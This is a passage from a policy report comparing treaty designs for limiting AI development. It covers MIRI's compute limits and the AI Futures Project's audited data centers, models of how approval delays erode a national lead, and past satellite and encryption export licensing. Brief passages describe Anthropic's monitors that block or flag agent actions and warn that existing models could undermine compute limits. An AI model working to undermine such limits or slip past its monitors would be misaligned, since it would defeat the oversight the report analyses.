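The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organization that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction, has drafted a very different agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress toward superintelligent AI, possibly for decades. Most of the draft consists of limits that nobody can waive by approving an application.

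The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and neither for smaller ones. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds that further training of an existing model would be illegal above 10²³ FLOP. For comparison, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

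A developer planning a run in the middle range would have to report its code, data and expected computing power. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run, and an international technical body could then monitor and pause it. Scher and colleagues would also have inspectors check that the run used only approved methods, perhaps from a fixed list, since a new method would be a sign of forbidden research. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would act by unanimous agreement and could veto the technical body's decisions. A state would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving.

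*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, handles approvals differently. Its international agency would approve a set of small changes to a training run in advance, so the developer would not have to reapply for each one. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the developer could go ahead. The agency could extend the deadline as often as it liked, though a state could appeal excessive delays. The agency's governing council would have 15 members and decide most questions by majority, so neither the United States nor China could block a decision alone.

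MIRI's limits on computing come close to a uniform rule, because the same thresholds would bind every party. They also give inspectors something physical to examine, since advanced AI training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Counting chips is easier than judging whether an official thought carefully before signing an approval.

Limits on computing would weaken over time if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train an AI of a given ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁴ FLOP today would need 10²² in a little over four years, since 3 to the power of 4.2 is about 100. Unless the parties had lowered the threshold, a developer could then train it without approval. The draft therefore restricts research into methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to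 train. The technical body would review some of this research and prohibit the rest.

Together, these rules would end most of the hypothetical self-improvement program, leaving little for either step-by-step approval or program-level authorization to govern. The program's training runs at the scale of today's leading models would be illegal. Many of its experiments might be small enough to fall below the computing limits, but the research restrictions would still apply to those aimed at a more capable general model.

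The research rules leave the most room for a loose reading. The draft permits work on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation, and a new training method could easily serve both a diagnostic tool and a general model. A state that classified doubtful work as medical would keep its researchers working and their knowledge current while its rival's researchers moved to other fields. States could also gain by reading the approval rule too strictly. Every run in the middle range needs the consent of both countries' inspectors, so either country could delay the other's work by finding fault with it. The other could retaliate in the same way, which might discourage the practice or stop all permitted training.

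The draft agreement is open to the obvious objection that it gives up too much. Scher and colleagues accept that it would forgo useful AI, surrender the American lead, cost industry money and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They reply that racing ahead is more dangerous, and they propose starting with transparency measures and adding limits in stages. They concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

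A technical gap may be more serious by now. Scher and colleagues wrote the draft mainly to control training, and they warned that if an AI able to automate much of AI research already existed, governments would also have to control its use, with more invasive measures. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. Coding is only part of AI research, but existing models, running legally in monitored data centers, could probably do more to undermine the computing limits than Scher and colleagues had planned for.

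### Audited data centers and open research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a less restrictive alternative in July 2026. In its scenario, Plan A, the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown" (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Companies in several countries keep developing AI, but superintelligence arrives around 2040 instead of 2030.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains that the two countries would first take joint control of the supply of new chips and track down existing ones, about 98.5% of which the project estimates they could find. The chips would then go into licensed data centers that each side's auditors could inspect. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Monitoring would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data center,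 according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo.

Companies could train models inside those data centers up to a capability limit, which both countries would raise at the same time and rate. The plan prohibits rapid "intelligence explosions" driven by automated AI research, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In the mid-2030s, the countries would pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts. They would spend roughly ten years using that AI, under guard, to work out how to make more powerful systems safe.

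The pause has a time limit because Alexander expects the deal to decay. Arms control agreements tend to collapse eventually, and better chips and algorithms would make hidden projects easier. He also assumes a cheating state would have hidden the missing 1.5% of chips, and the project calculates that it would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage. The two countries should therefore finish what they want to do before then.

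Plan A's closest substitute for approval is openness. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. If one government disliked an experiment in the other country, the two would discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it. A developer would need space in a licensed data center and would have to stay below the ceiling, but it would not need the rival government's permission before each experiment. Its own national regulator could impose further requirements.

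In *total research transparency would be nice*, an employee of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, argues that open research would help outside evaluators. They currently have to explain in advance why they need each piece of information, which makes it hard to find problems that nobody has thought of. Rules could also be vaguer, because competitors and independent scientists would notice when a company violated their spirit. The writer acknowledges that companies would lose enormously valuable secrets and that the United States would give up much of its lead.

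Openness would also reduce what a state could gain by interpreting the rules loosely. If Beijing let a Chinese company try something that American regulators thought reckless, American companies could read the method and use it, so the Chinese company would gain a head start of perhaps weeks. The exception is a state with hidden chips, which could use everyone else's published discoveries while publishing nothing about its own project.

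The main criticism of Plan A concerns who decides. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* cites a 2031 dispute in the scenario over a Chinese company's progress on AI that keeps learning after release. Chinese regulators consider it safe, but American regulators want a ban. The two presidents bargain and threaten until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The critic argues that an agreement should narrow what its parties have to bargain over, and that neither government would expose its economy to the other without knowing how the two would settle such disputes.

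One of Plan A's authors replied that the project had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure. The author added that settling cases one at a time, with all the research visible, would still improve on the present situation. It probably would, but the reply does not resolve the problem of the approval unit. Two governments would have to decide under pressure, for each new discovery, whether work may continue, and the state that wanted to continue would have a reason to prolong the dispute.

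A second dispute is about whether researchers should communicate freely. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that free communication would probably lead to an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make audited data centers almost irrelevant. Others replied that the plan tries to slow progress in algorithms and get most improvement from greater computing power, and that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. MIRI considers the spread of certain knowledge a danger to the agreement, while the AI Futures Project relies on it to keep the parties honest. Rodriguez and Cox report that the AI Futures Project puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%.

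### How the designs compare

An approval rule that works inside one country may be hard to use between rivals. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes, domestic regulators and treaty inspectors need substantially different things from hardware checks. Inspectors could rely on these checks most heavily if the agreement set physical limits. If it set a uniform approval rule or accepted different rules as equivalent, they would also have to examine approval records and the people who wrote them.

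| | Uniform rule | Equivalence | Physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden on developers | One application per unit: heavy if the unit is an experiment, light if it is a program | Varies by country, from one license to approval of every step | MIRI's draft stops the largest training runs and much research; Plan A allows work below a ceiling but exposes trade secrets |
| Discretion left to states | How to count doubtful steps and how thoroughly to review them | Which unit to use, how to review it and how much proof of safety to demand | Little over chips and computing thresholds; more over which research is too dangerous |
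| What must be checked | Whether each defined step had a real human review before it started | Whether different national systems achieve the same level of safety | Where the chips are and what they are running; for MIRI's draft, also what researchers are working on |

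## How do approval delays turn into lost ground?

Whether a state can safely adopt an approval rule before its rivals do depends on how much the rule slows its developers and how quickly a rival could take advantage. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the slowdown, but estimating the rival's speed requires a model of how it catches up.

### From a wait to a pace

Suppose a research cycle, from designing an experiment to acting on its result, takes τ (tau) days. An approval rule adds a wait of w days to some of these cycles. Let g be the share of cycles that have to wait and that developers can't cover by doing other work in parallel. The average cycle then takes τ + gw days instead of τ, so the developer's pace, as a fraction of its pace without the rule, is

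pace = 1 / (1 + gw/τ)

The formula is ordinary arithmetic and not a published result, and the inputs below are invented.

With a seven-day cycle and a three-day wait before every experiment, the developer needs ten days for what used to take seven, so pace is 1/(1 + 3/7), or 0.70. Program-level authorization slows the developer much less. If officials review the whole program once a year and take 30 days, only one of about 52 weekly cycles has to wait, and pace is about 0.92.

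If AI cuts the experiment cycle to one day while officials still need three days to answer, step-by-step approval leaves the developer at 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, of full pace. The yearly review, which takes 30 days, still leaves it at 0.92, because 30 days is the same share of a year however many experiments fit into it. Whether developers need approval for each step or once a year therefore matters more as research speeds up.

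A program license keeps this advantage only if it runs for a fixed time. If it instead covered a year's worth of work, and AI finished that work in a month, the developer would need a new license after each month of work, and a 30-day review would halve its pace. The formula also leaves out refusals, which could set a developer back far more than waiting, and the time researchers spend writing applications.

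### Batching, parallel work and faster reviewers

Developers could reduce the burden by putting several experiments in one application. If they filed five at a time, only one cycle in five would wait for approval. Pace would rise from 0.70 to 0.92 with weekly cycles, which is as good as the yearly program review, and from 0.25 to 0.63 with daily ones. But the second experiment in a batch often depends on the result of the first, so the application would have to describe what the developer would do after each possible result. The reviewer would be approving experiments that might never happen, and a large enough batch would amount to a small program license.

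Parallel work can fill some of the waiting time. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after finding preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), computing power for the affected kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers made up about 85% of the drop by giving more to other models. If developers could fill 85% of approval waits in the same way, g would be 0.15. A three-day wait would then leave them at 0.94 of full pace with weekly cycles and 0.69 with daily ones.

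That is probably too optimistic, because keeping chips busy doesn't guarantee progress, and the researchers presumably moved to work they had ranked lower. The new restrictions also didn't apply to the other models, whereas step-by-step approval would cover every self-improvement experiment. Some of the work also has to happen in order. In the hypothetical program of 200 experiments, the 81st can't start until the first training run has produced the model that designs it, and side work doesn't shorten that wait.

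Governments could hire more reviewers, but they might need many of them, because waits grow slowly at first as applications increase, then very quickly. If an office can handle ten applications a day on average and applications arrive at random, the standard queueing formula gives an average turnaround of half a day when eight arrive daily, two days when the average is 9.5, and ten days when it is 9.9. Faster research could therefore hurt developers in two ways, since more applications would lengthen the queue and each day of waiting would take up more of a shorter research cycle.

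Reviewers would also have to be very quick. To keep a developer at 90% of full pace, the wait for approval can be no more than a ninth of the cycle. That allows about 19 hours for a weekly cycle but only 2 hours and 40 minutes for a daily one, so reviewers would have to work at night if an experiment finished in the evening.

Anthropic already checks its agents much faster than that, but mostly with software. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's figures, describes a system that examines actions before agents take them. The system blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion agent decisions that Anthropic analyzed from August. A second system looks at finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 go to a person. Reviewing a billion decisions by hand, at a minute each, would have kept about 100,000 people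 busy for the month. Nobody proposes defining a step that narrowly, but the estimate shows roughly how far human review is from covering everything agents do. Automated checks could help a reviewer decide sooner, but the red line would still require a human's approval.

### Are research cycles getting shorter?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published a lot about automated research this autumn, but most of it covers how much work AI does rather than how long a research cycle takes.

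At OpenAI, agents worked less in total than the human research staff until June. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every human workday. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown. This number can rise because researchers run more experiments at once, even if no experiment finishes sooner.

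Agents are also finishing longer tasks alone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied a lot by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A cycle includes several kinds of work, so it can remain slow even if agents speed up most of them.

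Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's earlier data needed at least one human intervention. Requiring an approval at one of these points might add little delay if the researcher who was intervening could give it, but the developer would have to wait for an official if the law required one to approve.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed public measures of how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and where computing power goes. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. None of the work it measured was fully autonomous. The estimate is based on about 15,000 tasks drawn from company records in July. Claude researched how Anthropic did each kind of task and a separate copy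 of Claude graded how automated it was, so a mistake shared by both copies could easily go unnoticed.

After sending its own staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the underlying estimate at 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

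Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

Research is speeding up, but none of these figures measures the length of a cycle. If a doubling came entirely from shorter cycles, a seven-day cycle would shrink to three and a half days, and a three-day wait would reduce pace to 0.54 instead of 0.70. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, the cycle would be five days and the pace would be 0.63. If the gain came entirely from running more experiments in parallel, the pace would stay at 0.70.

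A developer at 0.54 of a doubled pace is still moving slightly faster than it did before AI sped up its work and the rule existed, but it is falling behind a rival that has doubled its pace without the rule. The wait also limits how much AI can speed up the developer's research, while the rival would face no such limit. Even if AI did the research instantly, a chain of experiments that each waited three days could move at most 2.3 times as fast as one with seven-day cycles and no wait.

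### How a follower closes the gap

In an AI race, the *leader* is the state whose developers have the most capable AI, and the *follower* is the rival next behind it. If the leader slows to 0.70 of its old pace, how much ground it loses depends on what was keeping the follower close, and is not simply 30% of its lead each year.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that a follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it learns from the leader through what he calls diffusion. Own research moves it forward at a steady speed, a. Diffusion closes a fixed share, δ (delta), of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is G, the follower's speed is

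a + δG

Diffusion is strongest when the follower is far behind and has much to learn. It fades as the follower approaches, and only own research can carry it past. *Catch-up time*, the time the follower would need to reach the leader's present capability if the leader stopped, is therefore longer than the lead itself. Gan's formula for it is

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

where ln is the natural logarithm. Catch-up time matters for treaties as well as races, because Gan also uses it to work out how long a state would have to answer a rival's secret advance.

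If progress is measured in months of the leader's work at full pace, the leader's original speed is 1 and a six-month lead is a gap of 6. If the follower has been keeping pace, a + 6δ must equal 1. Gan assumes a catch-up time of 12 months, which gives a second equation. The only solution is that the follower's own research speed, a, is about 0.20 and diffusion, δ, closes about 13% of the gap each month. The follower therefore gets a fifth of its progress from its own work and the rest from the leader.

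If the leader slows to a constant pace v, the gap approaches (v − a)/δ. This limit is positive when v is greater than a, so the follower never overtakes the leader, but at any v below a it eventually does. At a pace of 0.70, the gap shrinks to 4.2 after a year and then approaches 3.7. Catch-up time falls from 12 months to 9.9 over that year and would level off at about 9.3.

The table applies Gan's constant-speed formulas to the approval rules above, using invented waiting times. Gan does not model approval rules, so the calculation is this report's own.

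| Approval rule for the leader | Leader's pace | Gap after one year | Catch-up time after one year | Does the follower overtake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 6.0 | 12.0 months | No |
| One 30-day program review a year | 0.92 | 5.5 | 11.5 months | No |
| 3-day wait on every 7-day cycle | 0.70 | 4.2 | 9.9 months | No |
| 3-day wait on every 1-day cycle | 0.25 | 1.5 | 5.1 months | No |
| 5.7-day wait on every 1-day cycle | 0.15 | 0.9 | 3.5 months | Yes, after about 21 months |

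On these numbers, the leader loses its place only if the average wait for approval is more than 3.9 times as long as the cycle. With weekly cycles, that is an average of 27 days per experiment, and it is hard to imagine a government tolerating such a delay. With daily cycles it is about four days, which is ordinary for a government office.

The leader running at 0.25 keeps first place indefinitely, but its catch-up time eventually falls to about a month and a half. It could then lose the lead by slightly misjudging the rival's progress.

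The analysis so far holds the follower's own research (a) constant. If the follower's developers also use AI to speed up their work, a will rise, and the leader will have to move faster to stay ahead. Approvals could also increase diffusion (δ), because a developer that has to describe its next experiment to officials or foreign inspectors creates documents that a rival could steal. Under Gan's formulas, a 10% increase in diffusion would shorten the catch-up time by roughly 0.6 months, about as much as a 10% increase in the follower's own research.

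### How far ahead is the United States?

Gan takes his figures for the lead and catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, which proposed four to eight months for the lead and roughly a year for catching up. These are the group's judgments for a scenario, not measurements of American and Chinese AI. The 12-to-24-month American lead mentioned earlier also comes from a scenario.

A longer lead makes a strict approval rule safer if the follower still gets the same share of its progress from its own research, because doubling the lead then doubles the catch-up time. But if catch-up time stays at 12 months, a longer lead makes the rule less safe, because it means that the follower depends less on diffusion.

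With a four-month lead, the follower's own research supplies only about 6% of its progress, so the leader could slow to 0.06 of its old pace without losing first place. That share rises to about 42% with an eight-month lead. A leader with daily cycles and three-day approval waits runs at 0.25 of its old pace, so it would lose first place after about 21 months with an eight-month lead but stay ahead with a six-month lead.

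A government considering step-by-step approval would want to know both how many months behind its rival is and how well that rival could do alone. Benchmark scores don't measure the second, because a model that copies another developer's methods may score the same as one that rests on original work. Comparisons of released models also leave out the models companies haven't released. METR reviewed data on some of Anthropic's unreleased models, but a foreign government would usually have to guess.

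### When restraint at home raises the danger abroad

A leader that slows down can lose its lead. Gan concludes that some domestic rules also raise the chance of a global catastrophe when the leader restrains itself and the follower keeps racing.

His scenario assumes that, at full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader's own development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which rises to 80% if the follower races too. He takes the 75% figure from the AI Futures Project as an illustration, not an estimate.

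One rule would set a monthly ceiling on risk, slowing the leader whenever its AI becomes too dangerous. Another would require the leader's researchers to use an older model. Without a follower, the ceiling would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the older-model rule would reduce it to 68%. With a follower racing, the ceiling raises the chance from 80% to 97%, and the older-model rule raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when AI is most capable and most dangerous. This gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous level, having done less safety research.

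| What the leader does while the follower races | Chance of catastrophe if the danger ends when one country finishes | Chance if it lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Obeys a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Uses older models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives the computing power to customers | 71% | 96% |
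| Puts 5% of computing power into research and 25% into safety throughout | 41% | 86% |

The percentages in the first column depend on the assumption that whichever country finishes first can end the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI defensively. Gan calls this a substantive assumption. Without it, in the second column, neither rule does harm. The risk ceiling makes no visible difference, and using older models helps slightly. His warning about domestic rules therefore depends heavily on this assumption.

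Like the risk ceiling, step-by-step approval could slow the leader most at a late stage, when it is more dangerous for the follower to draw level. In Gan's scenario, research productivity rises tenfold on the way to the more advanced AI. If all of that gain came from shorter cycles, a seven-day cycle would shrink to 17 hours, and a fixed three-day wait per cycle would reduce the leader's pace from 0.70 of what it would be without the wait to 0.19 by the end. A program review before the work began would put the delay early, where it does less to help the follower catch up at a dangerous stage. This comparison leaves out the purpose of approvals, which is to let a reviewer stop a dangerous step, and a refusal would matter most at the late steps.

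The risk from a delay seems to depend heavily on what developers do while they wait. Gan's 12-month pause leaves a 29% chance of catastrophe if the computing power goes to safety research and a 71% chance if it goes to customers. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that developers would soon reuse idle chips, but most of OpenAI's went to training and experiments on other models. An approval rule could require developers to spend some of the waiting time on safety research, since they would otherwise probably choose whatever paid best.

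### How closeness changes safety choices

Gan's model sets the follower's behavior in advance. In other models, each side decides how careful to be, and in several of them a close race makes both sides less careful.

The best-known is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that their own model gives the same results as this one in the extreme case where the better performer always wins. Two states have different levels of capability. Each chooses how much safety to buy, from 0 to 1, and every unit of safety costs it a unit of performance. The winner uses the technology, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster. When both states know each other's capability, the leader chooses

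safety = capability gap / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how badly a state minds losing to its rival. With an enmity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.67, so the chance of disaster is about one in three. If the gap shrinks by 30%, to 0.42, safety falls to 0.47, and disaster becomes slightly more likely than not. In Gan's model, a leader running at 0.70 also loses 30% of its gap in a year. The two models measure gaps on different scales, so the comparison is loose, but it shows how a modest delay could change a leader's choices.

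Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the assumption that the better performer always wins. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance greatly improves a state's chance of winning. States have little reason to cut corners on safety when the outcome depends heavily on luck, so more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Dropping the assumption also changes the effect of secrecy. States that can see each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and drastically reduce safety. On balance, openness makes the race safer unless it is highly decisive.

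They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. The United States had not been hurrying its satellite program until the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed how close the rivals were. The Americans launched their own satellite four months later, after a failed attempt in December. With missiles, the problem was secrecy. Soviet leaders boasted of an arsenal they didn't have, and the Americans, believing themselves far behind, raced to build their own. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles to their 40.

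An approval rule could slow the leading state and narrow its lead, and if the approvals are public, the rival can also see how small the lead has become. A state with a long lead might publish its approvals to show a rival that racing is hopeless, but when the lead is short, publishing them could prompt the rival to speed up.

An approval requirement offers some protection, because the leader can't respond by cutting safety measures the law requires. These models leave this out because they treat safety as a free choice. But the law doesn't bind the follower. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, when rivals are only moderately hostile, a state that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A rule that let the follower catch up could remove that restraint.

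The size of the follower's advantage depends on the approval unit. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over a series of development rounds, in which developers who follow safety procedures move at a speed of 1 and those who ignore them move at a speed s greater than 1. By the pace formula, s would be 4 for a three-day wait on a daily cycle, about 1.4 for the same wait on a weekly cycle, and 1.08 for a yearly program review.

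Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap between bitter enemies increases the risk. A leader whose rival is both hostile and far behind may therefore have less reason to fear losing a little ground than a leader whose rival is close.

### If the follower has the stricter rule

The stricter state might be the follower. If it required approval for every step and the leader did not, it would fall further behind, though perhaps not by much.

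If the follower's own research slows to 0.70 of its previous speed while diffusion continues as before, Gan's constant-speed formulas with a six-month lead give a catch-up time of 14.2 months, up from 12. But the follower's lag behind a leader at full speed grows only from 6 months to about 6.5, because a wider gap gives it more to learn from the leader. The follower could therefore be strict and lose little ground, as long as the leader kept publishing, or leaking, its best ideas.

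Using somebody else's idea usually takes experiments and training runs. If those also needed approval, diffusion would slow to 0.70 of its normal rate, as would the follower's own research. Catch-up time would rise to about 17 months, and the lag would eventually reach about 9 months. With daily cycles and three-day waits, the follower would be more than 13 months behind after a year. A follower would care a great deal about whether reproducing a known method counts as a step of self-improvement, and it would have good reason to write the rule to exclude such work.

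The follower's rule would give the leader some safety as well as a longer lead. In Gan's full model, cutting the follower's own research speed by 25% lets the leader pause for 13.5 months instead of 12 before the follower overtakes. If the leader uses the extra time, the chance of catastrophe falls from 29% to 24%. Gan is considering hardware restrictions, but an approval rule that slowed the follower's research by the same amount would have the same effect in the model. However, the leader would have to choose to pause, and a strict follower could not force it to.

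## What happened when states licensed the same technology differently?

Gan's model shows how a follower could gain on a leader that slows down, but its inputs are guesses. Some effects of older licensing rules have been measured. The United States has several times required permission for work that foreign companies could do more freely, including in commercial satellites, encryption and the first tests of new drugs in people. In all three cases, the government later loosened its rules, or began to, and cited foreign competition as a reason.

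### Commercial satellites, 1999 to 2014

In 1998, a major American satellite manufacturer faced allegations that it had given China technology useful for missiles. GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the two departments that could license such exports. According to its report *Export Controls* (1998), the Commerce Department gave great weight to commercial outcomes, while the State Department emphasized foreign policy. Congress chose the State Department to license satellite exports, and from 1999 the law treated all satellites and their parts as munitions and barred the president from reclassifying them.

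*Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), by the Departments of Defense and State, describes the United States as the only space-faring nation that controlled all commercial satellites as munitions. The United States' main competitors classed them as "dual-use" goods, with both civilian and military uses, and restricted them less.

Each approval covered a narrow activity. A company needed a license to export a satellite or a part, and a separate Technical Assistance Agreement to hold technical discussions with a foreign customer or take part in bidding. A foreign buyer needed another license to transfer a satellite containing an American part. One large contractor complained that it had to give 45 days' notice of meetings abroad so that a Defense Department monitor could attend.

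The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) has the best record of the waits. It used a compulsory government survey of 274 companies and business units, of which 202 answered. The average time to approve an agreement roughly doubled, from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006, while the number of agreements submitted rose by only 37%. Submissions fell from 829 in 2005 to 698 in 2006, but the average wait still rose, probably because officials were working through a backlog.

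Officials denied only 0.8% to 1.4% of munitions license applications a year. The Departments of Defense and State reported that in 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 satellite-related licenses for 36 partner countries, approved 95.7% of them without conditions, and denied or returned 0.3%. Low refusal rates don't prove that a review is useless, since companies may not apply for licenses they expect officials to refuse, and 16% of the surveyed companies had decided not to apply in future. But the two departments concluded that much of the licensing burden fell on transfers they would have approved anyway.

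Companies blamed the munitions rules for $2.35 billion in lost sales from 2003 to 2006, mainly because of the waits. That was about 1% of American space revenue but 17% of foreign sales, according to *The Myth of ITAR-Free*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The estimate comes from the companies themselves, which wanted lighter rules. They also reported spending about $49 million a year on complying with export controls. If both figures are right, they lost about 12 times as much in sales each year as they spent on compliance.

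The Air Force Research Laboratory also compared market shares before and after the change:

| | 1994–1998 | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US share of satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (from 1996) | 52% | 42% |
| US share of commercial communications satellites launched | 84% | 79% | 65% |
| US share of those in geostationary orbit | 72% | 66% | 62% |
| European share of commercial communications satellites launched | 9% | 11% | 23% |

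The fall in the American share of geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, is probably the fairest measure, because the large groups of low-orbit satellites that American companies built for Iridium and Globalstar in the late 1990s temporarily inflated the American share of all launches. Excluding those satellites, the American share fell by 10 percentage points in about eight years.

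Some of that loss would probably have happened under any licensing rule. European governments were building up their own space industries, and American companies also complained of "buy European" preferences, subsidies and their own high prices. The American share of commercial rocket launches fell from 40% to 20% over roughly the same period, which the laboratory attributed mainly to price competition and changes in the kinds of satellite customers wanted. Nobody surveyed similar American companies that the new rules didn't cover, so the study can't separate the effect of the rules from other causes.

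Campaigners for reform used more dramatic numbers. A Breaking Defense piece cited a CSIS estimate that the American share of space commerce had dropped from about 70% to less than 30% by 2008. The Air Force study put the American share of the world market for space products and services at about 60% in 2006. The two estimates presumably count different things.

Customers also learned to do without American parts, which may have done more lasting damage. European manufacturers advertised "ITAR-free" satellites, which contained nothing subject to the munitions rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. More than a third of the surveyed companies said that "ITAR-free" products had affected them. The American companies claimed that the European Space Agency had paid for substitutes. The Defense and State Departments agreed that uncertainty about licenses had encouraged ITAR-free designs,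 and added that fewer American sales left the government knowing less about foreign space programs.

The industry as a whole did not shrink, however. The surveyed companies' total sales rose 44% between 2003 and 2006, and their research spending grew by about 8% a year. Foreign customers accounted for only 6% to 10.5% of sales, so a large home market protected most of the business from export rules.

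Strict controls also had a security rationale. GAO's *Satellite Export Safeguards*, from 1999, described monitoring problems and unauthorized transfers of technology during foreign launches. By 2012 the two departments still wanted strict control of launch know-how, but thought the blanket rule put American manufacturers at a "distinct competitive disadvantage" with no noticeable benefit to security. Foreign suppliers could sell much of the same equipment. Congress restored the president's power to reclassify satellites, and most of the new rules took effect on 10 November 2014. The Office of Space Commerce's *Export Controls*, which gives that date, lists a more competitive space industry among the reform's goals.

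The departments' plan let companies send most of the released items to the 36 partner countries without a license for each transfer. But it kept a presumption of refusal for China, which applied even to a European satellite with a single specially designed American connector.

### Encryption exports, up to 2000

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes a conflict between American intelligence agencies, which wanted to keep reading foreign messages, and American companies, which wanted to sell secure products abroad. The government did not limit the use of encryption at home. Its export licensing still affected domestic products, because most companies didn't want to pay for two versions of the same software, as the Congressional Research Service's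 *Encryption Technology* explains.

Between 1998 and 2000, the US government changed its encryption export rules so that one approval could cover more sales. In 1998 it relaxed controls on weaker encryption and on sales of stronger products to certain customers, such as insurance companies. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption of any strength to most customers after one technical review, without a separate license for each sale. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that the government broadened parts of that plan after criticism from companies and privacy groups, and issued the new rules in January 2000. By October, exporters to 23 countries could ship most products as soon as they notified the government.

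Comparable figures on waiting times and market share are hard to find for encryption. American companies argued that the licensing rules reduced their market share and helped foreign rivals, but they made this claim during a lobbying campaign. The case is better evidence of why a government loosens a rule, because officials were very open about their reasons.

In mid-2000, William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official responsible for encryption export controls, told a conference that the United States would relax them again if the European Union weakened its own, as WilmerHale's *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon* reported. The EU did so, and Washington announced matching changes on 17 July, which took effect on 19 October. The Bureau of Export Administration's *U.S. Updates Encryption Export Rules to European Union and Other Trading Partners* (2000) explained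 that following the European rules would ensure the "continued competitiveness of U.S. industry".

This is the kind of competition in leniency that a uniform approval unit should prevent. The United States cited a more permissive European rule as its reason for loosening its own, and the change took only three months. But competition wasn't the only pressure. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes a long struggle between the computer industry and the government, and some critics thought the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The growth of online business had also made secure software more valuable to everyone. And because Europe and the United States were allies, Washington had less to fear from loosening rules on both sides than it would from a similar move by China on AI.

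### First tests of new drugs in people

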